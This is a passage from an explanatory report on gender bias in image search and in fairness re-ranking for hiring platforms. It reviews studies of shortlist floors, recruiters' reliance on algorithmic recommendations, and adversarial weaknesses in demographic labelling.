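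A Google image search for "CEO" returned about the share of women that job statistics would predict, but "CEO United States" returned almost all men and "CEO UK" returned only men. Bing's results changed in the same way. "CEO" and "chief executive officer" also returned noticeably different shares of women, though the gap narrowed lower in the results. On all four main search engines, adding a country changed the gender balance for some occupations, most clearly in the first 50 images.

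Feng and Shah measured bias as the KL divergence between women's real share of the job and their share of the first k images, averaged over every k. The query "CEO United States" scored 0.172 on Google. With natural logarithms, a list would score about the same if women were 28% of real chief executives but 8% of the images at every k. The highest score was 0.189, for software developers.

In the University of Washington's announcement of the study, Chirag Shah compared correcting one search at a time to "whack-a-mole". It is plausible that Google works this way, but the study can't confirm it because Google doesn't disclose how it selects images. Adding a country may also change the kind of picture that fits the query. "CEO" may bring up posed stock photographs, while "CEO United States" may bring up the heads of actual large companies. Lam and colleagues note that women led only 4.8% of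 Fortune 500 companies at the time. Whatever the cause, the experiment shows that balanced results for one wording don't carry over to another.

Feng and Shah tried three ways to re-rank the images they had collected. The first swaps images at random, and the second does too, but is less likely to move the most relevant ones. For each place in the ranking, the third, which they call fairness-greedy, finds the gender furthest below its real share and moves up the next image labelled with that gender. This works much like a floor on every prefix and needs the same two inputs, labels and target shares.

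For "CEO United States", fairness-greedy cut the score from 0.172 to 0.021, and FA\*IR cut it to 0.084. Random swapping's best average was only 0.144, and its results varied widely between runs, so the university's statement that all three methods succeeded for this query overstates the result. Fairness-greedy had the lowest score for nine of the ten occupations, as expected, since it directly reduces the gap that the score measures.

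### Later checks of image search

Several later studies have examined search results for gender balance, but none was designed to compare an occupation query with a reworded version of it.

For *Perceptions in Pixels* (2024), Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues ran 54,070 real queries from 643 US residents on Google and Bing in August 2022. They kept the 1,481 that asked for pictures of people without specifying who. In a labelled sample of the resulting images, men and women appeared about equally often, but about two-thirds of the images showed people in the lightest three of ten skin tones. Fashion was the most common subject, so the gender result is weak evidence about occupations.

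Scimex's *Online images aren't keeping up when it comes to addressing gender bias* describes a study in *Nature* of more than a million images from Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, covering about 3,500 social categories. The Fuller Project reports that about 64% of the Google images showed males and that searches for "CEO" strongly favoured men.

Searches for politicians gave a different result. For *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026) searched Google in 56 countries in August 2023 for the name of each parliamentary chamber followed by "person". Women made up about 29% of the images for lower houses, close to their share of seats. A search engine can therefore match the real proportion of women without a correction for the particular query, at least where photographs of the real members are plentiful.

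### Which designs are open to attack

A hiring system is vulnerable to the image attack if it derives group labels, or embeddings that stand in for them, from material the candidate controls, such as photographs, first names and profile wording. Removing the labels does not protect the system, as the attack on Shopify's method shows.

A correction tied to particular queries can be avoided by changing the query. For example, if a job platform applied floors only to a list of common job titles, a recruiter could escape them by typing an unusual one, perhaps without meaning to. LinkedIn's re-ranker prevented this by applying to every search, although a recruiter's filters could still lower the floor for women.

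Researchers have tested few defences. The most promising one for image models in general is *adversarial training*, training a model on altered examples so that it learns to resist them. Ghosh and colleagues note that it takes a lot of computation, makes the model less accurate on ordinary images and stops only some attacks. Attackers have also defeated several other published defences. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, changing the image model behind the re-ranker made only a small difference.

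Their main recommendation, which they didn't test, is to get demographic data from a source that attackers can't influence, such as people who state their own group with informed consent, or human labellers whose judgements have been checked for bias. Self-reporting would stop a website from relabelling the people in its pictures, since those people have no part in the attack, but it would not stop M4, who supplies the label himself and gains from changing it. Human labellers would be harder for him to fool, but using them brings back the errors and objections that come with judging people by their photographs.

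If a correction applies only to particular queries, the remedy is to re-rank every search by the same rule and test that rule with reworded versions of common queries. Feng and Shah showed that such re-ranking can work on saved images, but they could not test it inside a live search engine.

Neither the system's own labels nor NDCG will reveal an attack, so an operator also needs to sample lists and recount the groups, using labels that did not come from the candidates or from the system's tools for guessing group membership.

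## When a recruiter makes the final choice

A floor controls who appears on a list, but a person decides whom to hire. In the pool of ten, a floor of two women gives the recruiter a list of M1, M2, M3, W1 and W2. If there are three jobs to fill and the recruiter agrees with the scores, W1 and W2 get interviews but the three men get the jobs, as they would have without the floor.

*Hiring with Algorithmic Fairness Constraints* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2023) describes how Facebook ran into this problem with human recruiters. In 2016 Facebook gave recruiters a point for each hire and an extra point if the hire added to the company's diversity. The managers who made the offers had no such incentive. Many of the new candidates got no offer, and the recruiters went back to their usual methods. LinkedIn's live test of its re-ranker counted messages but did not record how many went to women, so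 it can't show whether the re-ranker had the same problem.

### An experiment with stand-in employers

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested whether re-ranking changes whom people choose. They recruited 1,079 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to act as employers. For each of three kinds of job (moving assistance, event staffing and shopping), participants saw ten candidates on one screen and ranked their top four. The candidates' records came from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and showed each person's number of completed jobs, reviews and reliability.

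Every list had seven men and three women, with most of the women in the bottom half. Some participants saw TaskRabbit's order, others a random order and others DetGreedy's order. The table shows the share of choices that went to women, which would be 30% if participants picked at random.

| Job | Choices counted | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | DetGreedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | First | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
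| | All four | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | First | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| | All four | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | First | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| | All four | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

DetGreedy had a large effect on first choices and a much smaller one on the full set of four, so an employer with a single job to fill would notice the difference most. A random order produced a good part of the same gain, so DetGreedy helped partly by undoing the disadvantage TaskRabbit's order created.

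The correction was also probably stronger than the paper states. The paper gives women's target share as 42%, their share of TaskRabbit's workers, but its reported order puts women second, fourth and sixth, which is what DetGreedy produces for a target of 58%. A target of 42% would have put them third, fifth and eighth, and might have helped them less.

### Where re-ranking helped

The effect depended on how the women's records compared with the men's. Sühr and colleagues used three lists of candidates. The next table shows women's share of all four choices, first under TaskRabbit's order and then under DetGreedy.

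| Candidates | Moving assistance | Event staffing | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women had completed far fewer jobs | 16.5% → 18.4% | 18.4% → 22.9% | 19.7% → 25.8% |
| Women's records were as good or better | 41.4% → 45.5% | 49.2% → 46.9% | 46.7% → 48.7% |
| Records were similar, but women ranked last | 11.9% → 21.6% | 22.1% → 27.5% | 19.0% → 24.1% |

When the women had good records, participants often chose them even when they ranked low, and re-ranking added little. Re-ranking helped most consistently in the third list, where participants had little reason to prefer anyone based on the records and the order could affect their choice. Each figure is based on about 60 participants, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

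Sühr and colleagues conclude that fair ranking works less well where employers have a persistent preference for one sex, as they did for moving jobs. Their figures only partly support this. Across the three lists, re-ranking raised women's share most for moving jobs, though their share was still lowest there. The clearest evidence for the conclusion is in the first list, where women's share for moving jobs rose by only two points.

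Other participants saw the same lists with the sexes swapped, so that three men competed with seven women. With DetGreedy's order and the records from the first list, men received 23.3% of the choices for moving jobs, while women with identical records had received 18.4%. For event staffing and shopping, participants chose minority candidates more often when the minority was women than when it was men. Over all three lists, men in the minority got 28% to 29% of the choices and women in the minority got 32% to 33%.

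Sühr and colleagues also read 100 of the participants' longer explanations of their choices. About 12% of these participants had deliberately tried to balance men and women, while 35% said they wanted to treat similar people alike regardless of gender. Some picked people from the bottom of the list to give beginners a chance. Others knowingly favoured one sex for one job and made up for it in another. An operator's floor therefore adds to whatever balancing employers already do. In the second list, women were already doing well, so the floor had little left to correct.

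The participants were not recruiters and hired nobody, so the percentages are a poor guide to any real platform. The single screen may also have understated the benefit of a high rank, because a recruiter who has to scroll through 25 or 100 profiles is more likely to stop before reaching the bottom.

### Equal shortlists, unequal hires

*Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) shows that a balanced shortlist can lead to unbalanced hires even when the manager has no prejudice. In its model, men and women are equally able, but more men apply. An algorithm scores everyone and shortlists equal numbers of each sex. A manager then rates the people on the shortlist and hires everyone above the same standard for both sexes. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of the Rooney Rule, by contrast, assumes a biased committee.

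Who gets hired depends on how closely the manager's ratings agree with the algorithm's scores. Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply, the shortlist has 20 places and the manager hires ten people. The shortlist takes the ten highest-scoring men (one in seven) and the ten highest-scoring women (one in three), so some of these women have lower scores than men who missed the shortlist.

- If the manager's ratings match the scores exactly, she hires the ten best applicants. Since ability is the same in both groups, these are on average seven men and three women. All ten would have been on a shortlist chosen by score alone, so the equal numbers have changed nothing.
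- If her ratings have nothing to do with the scores, the lower bar for women doesn't matter to her. The ten women look as good to her as the ten men, and on average she hires five of each.

Real managers fall somewhere between these extremes. The more a manager agrees with the algorithm, the more often she will also judge the extra women weaker and turn them down. Training the algorithm to imitate the manager therefore weakens the effect of the equal shortlist.

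This argument concerns shortlists that give a group more than its share of the applicants. A proportional floor of 30% would have no effect in the model, because equal ability already produces 30%, but it matters when the scores are wrong. If the system records each woman in the pool of ten at 80% of her true score, the floor of two puts W1 on the shortlist, with a true score of 0.875. A manager with three jobs to fill who judges accurately then hires M1, M2 and W1, while one who shares the system's error hires three men.

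In the model, fewer women are also hired if the algorithm predicts the manager's ratings less accurately for women than for men, because the women it shortlists are then closer to a random selection by the manager's standard. This happens whether or not the shortlist has equal numbers of women and men.

Agreement between the algorithm and the manager also lowers the quality of the people hired, because a manager who tends to agree with the algorithm is less likely to catch its mistakes. Parasurama and Ipeirotis prove that, for a given accuracy of each, hires are best when the algorithm's scores and the manager's ratings are uncorrelated.

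### Estimates from 800,000 applications

To see where real employers fall, Parasurama and Ipeirotis used records of 799,108 applications for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies. A typical job drew 233 applicants, of whom about 36 passed the first screening and seven passed the first interview. The records contained decisions but no scores, so they trained one language model to predict from a CV who would pass the screening, and another to predict who would then pass the interview. They treated the two models' outputs as the screener's and the manager's scores.

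The correlation between the two averaged 0.43. They used this figure in the model to calculate the effect of making every shortlist half women, for jobs in which women were a minority of applicants.

| Job type | Correlation | Women among applicants | Women on the shortlist | Women past the interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and technical | 0.45 | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Product and design | 0.44 | 33% | 50% | 43% |
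| Finance and accounting | 0.49 | 35% | 50% | 45% |
| Legal and public relations | 0.35 | 35% | 50% | 44% |
| Customer service | 0.44 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| All jobs | 0.43 | 31% | 50% | 41% |

About half of the gain on the shortlist remained after the interview. Parasurama and Ipeirotis attribute the differences between job types mainly to the correlation, which tends to be higher where a CV can show the relevant skills. The table only weakly supports this. Finance and legal jobs had the same share of women among applicants and the most different correlations, yet they ended up within a point of each other. In the paper's regression over 254 jobs, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers women's share of the finalists by about four points, while raising their share of applicants by ten points increases it by about ten. For engineering jobs, getting more women to apply would probably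 do more than changing the algorithm.

The estimated correlation may also be too high. The second model predicts the manager's decisions from the CV alone, so it misses anything she learns only by talking to the candidate. If her real ratings correlate less with the screening scores, equal shortlists would lead her to hire more women than the table suggests.

### Shortlisting people the manager would miss

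As a remedy, Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose an algorithm that complements the manager instead of copying her. Ideally, it would learn from employees' later performance and look for strong candidates whom the manager tends to overlook but would still find competitive.

The tested version is simpler. It shortlists equal numbers of high-scoring men and women, while keeping the manager's predicted ratings of the two groups as close as possible. In the earlier example, W3's true score is 0.90, but the system gives her only 0.60 because of a career gap, so she misses the shortlist under an ordinary floor of two. If the second model predicts that the manager would disregard the gap, the new method can shortlist W3 in place of W2. With three jobs to fill, the manager would then hire M1, M2 and W3.

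In simulations, with one model acting as the screener and another as the manager, this method led to more women being hired than any of the six alternatives, including shortlisting equal numbers of men and women. Requiring shortlists to match the gender mix of the applicants slightly reduced the number of women hired, because the screeners at these companies had been passing women at a higher rate than men. The new method lowered the quality of hires only slightly, but the evidence for this is weak because the companies' data contained no measure of job performance. The researchers instead generated one at random to fit various assumed levels of accuracy.

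The method can narrow the gap between the groups either by finding women the manager will rate highly or by leaving out men she would have rated highly. Leaving out those men would be hard to justify to them, and the paper does not report how often the algorithm did so.

The simulated manager also never reacts to the policy. A real manager might notice that women now reach the interview with lower scores and begin to doubt all female candidates. Parasurama and Ipeirotis cite research that found affirmative action can attach this kind of stigma even to people who did not benefit from it. The study covers only gender, and only at technology companies, and it models whether candidates pass a first interview.

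US law is a larger obstacle. Parasurama and Ipeirotis explain that companies aim these policies at the shortlist because the law forbids quotas for hires. But shortlisting equal numbers of men and women from an unequal pool requires a different cut-off for each sex, which Title VII forbids for employment-related tests. In the example with 100 applicants, 33% of the women and 14% of the men reach the shortlist. The men's rate is 43% of the women's, far below the 80% threshold in the four-fifths rule.

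### Do recruiters follow the ranking?

Everything so far assumes that recruiters judge candidates for themselves. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people mostly followed recommendations presented as coming from an AI system. The 528 participants each read sets of five CVs and chose three people to interview from each set. Four of the five candidates were qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. All five had men's names. The researchers made up the recommendations and showed them in only some rounds.

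Without advice, participants choosing for well-paid jobs picked a White majority 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the system recommended only the White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-White candidates. Low-paid jobs showed the same pattern. In some conditions, even participants who called the advice poor or unimportant moved towards it. Balanced recommendations left choices roughly balanced, which is encouraging for re-ranking. But the four qualified candidates were designed to be about equally good, so a recommendation mainly broke ties. A recruiter comparing W2 with M4, who scored 0.15 more, has a reason to reject a recommendation of W2.

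Professionals followed an algorithm's grades much less closely in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission. In this experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants. Some saw grades from a system that ignored gender and nationality, and others saw grades from one that favoured men and Germans. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, although following the system would have earned most of them more money.

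Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the biased one. Without any system, they slightly favoured women. The fair system removed that preference, and the biased one turned it into a preference for men. The fair system did not reduce nationality bias. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices just as much with a system as without one. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination, although the AI Act relies on it as a safeguard.

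The two experiments differ in how strongly people followed the advice, probably because the European participants could see how the applicants differed and had already stated what they valued. In both, biased advice shifted choices toward the group it favored. A floor that improves the list should therefore somewhat influence the final choice, but an operator can't count on recruiters following the list 90% of the time.

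Kaya and Bogers studied real recruiting at Jobindex, the Danish portal described in the first section. Its recommender has no floors, and recruiters may skip its suggestions. Over 58,765 jobs, they divided the rate at which women in the CV database were chosen by the rate for men, so a value of 1 means parity.

| Who was chosen | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|
| The recommender's top candidates, with no human involved | 0.70 |
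| People contacted by recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| People contacted by recruiters who checked them | 0.85 |
| – chosen from the recommendations | 0.79 |
| – found in the recruiters' own searches afterwards | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together do better than either alone. Their best-supported finding is that recruiters chose a more balanced group from the recommendations than the top of the list offered. The comparison between 0.81 and 0.85 is weaker evidence because recruiters decided which jobs to check, often by difficulty and industry. The recommender's top candidates were also more balanced for the jobs recruiters checked, at 0.71, which implies about 0.68 for the jobs they skipped. That gap is almost as large in proportion, so the kind of job may explain most of the difference between 0.81 and 0.85.

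It is unclear why recruiters' choices were more balanced, since the search results hide names, photographs and gender. Balance did not appear to reduce replies, as jobs with more balanced contact lists had a very slightly higher rate of positive responses.

Recruiters can also choose differently when a system gives them new information. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on the hiring platform micro1, where two of the researchers work. An AI system interviewed applicants for technical jobs. Half the candidates went to recruiters who saw the interview reports as well as the CVs, and half to recruiters who saw only the CVs. Hiring managers who didn't know which group a candidate came from then passed 46% of the first group's shortlist and 29% of the second's. The recruiters with reports had picked people with weaker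 CV scores, which fits the prediction that a second source of information helps most when it differs from the first. The margin of error is wide, and the experiment did not involve floors.

About three-quarters of the applicants invited to the interview never completed it. Aka and colleagues cite another randomised study, of about 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs, in which requiring an AI-graded interview roughly halved the number who continued, and women were among those it deterred most. A floor can't make up for applicants who have dropped out, and a proportional floor gets lower as they leave.
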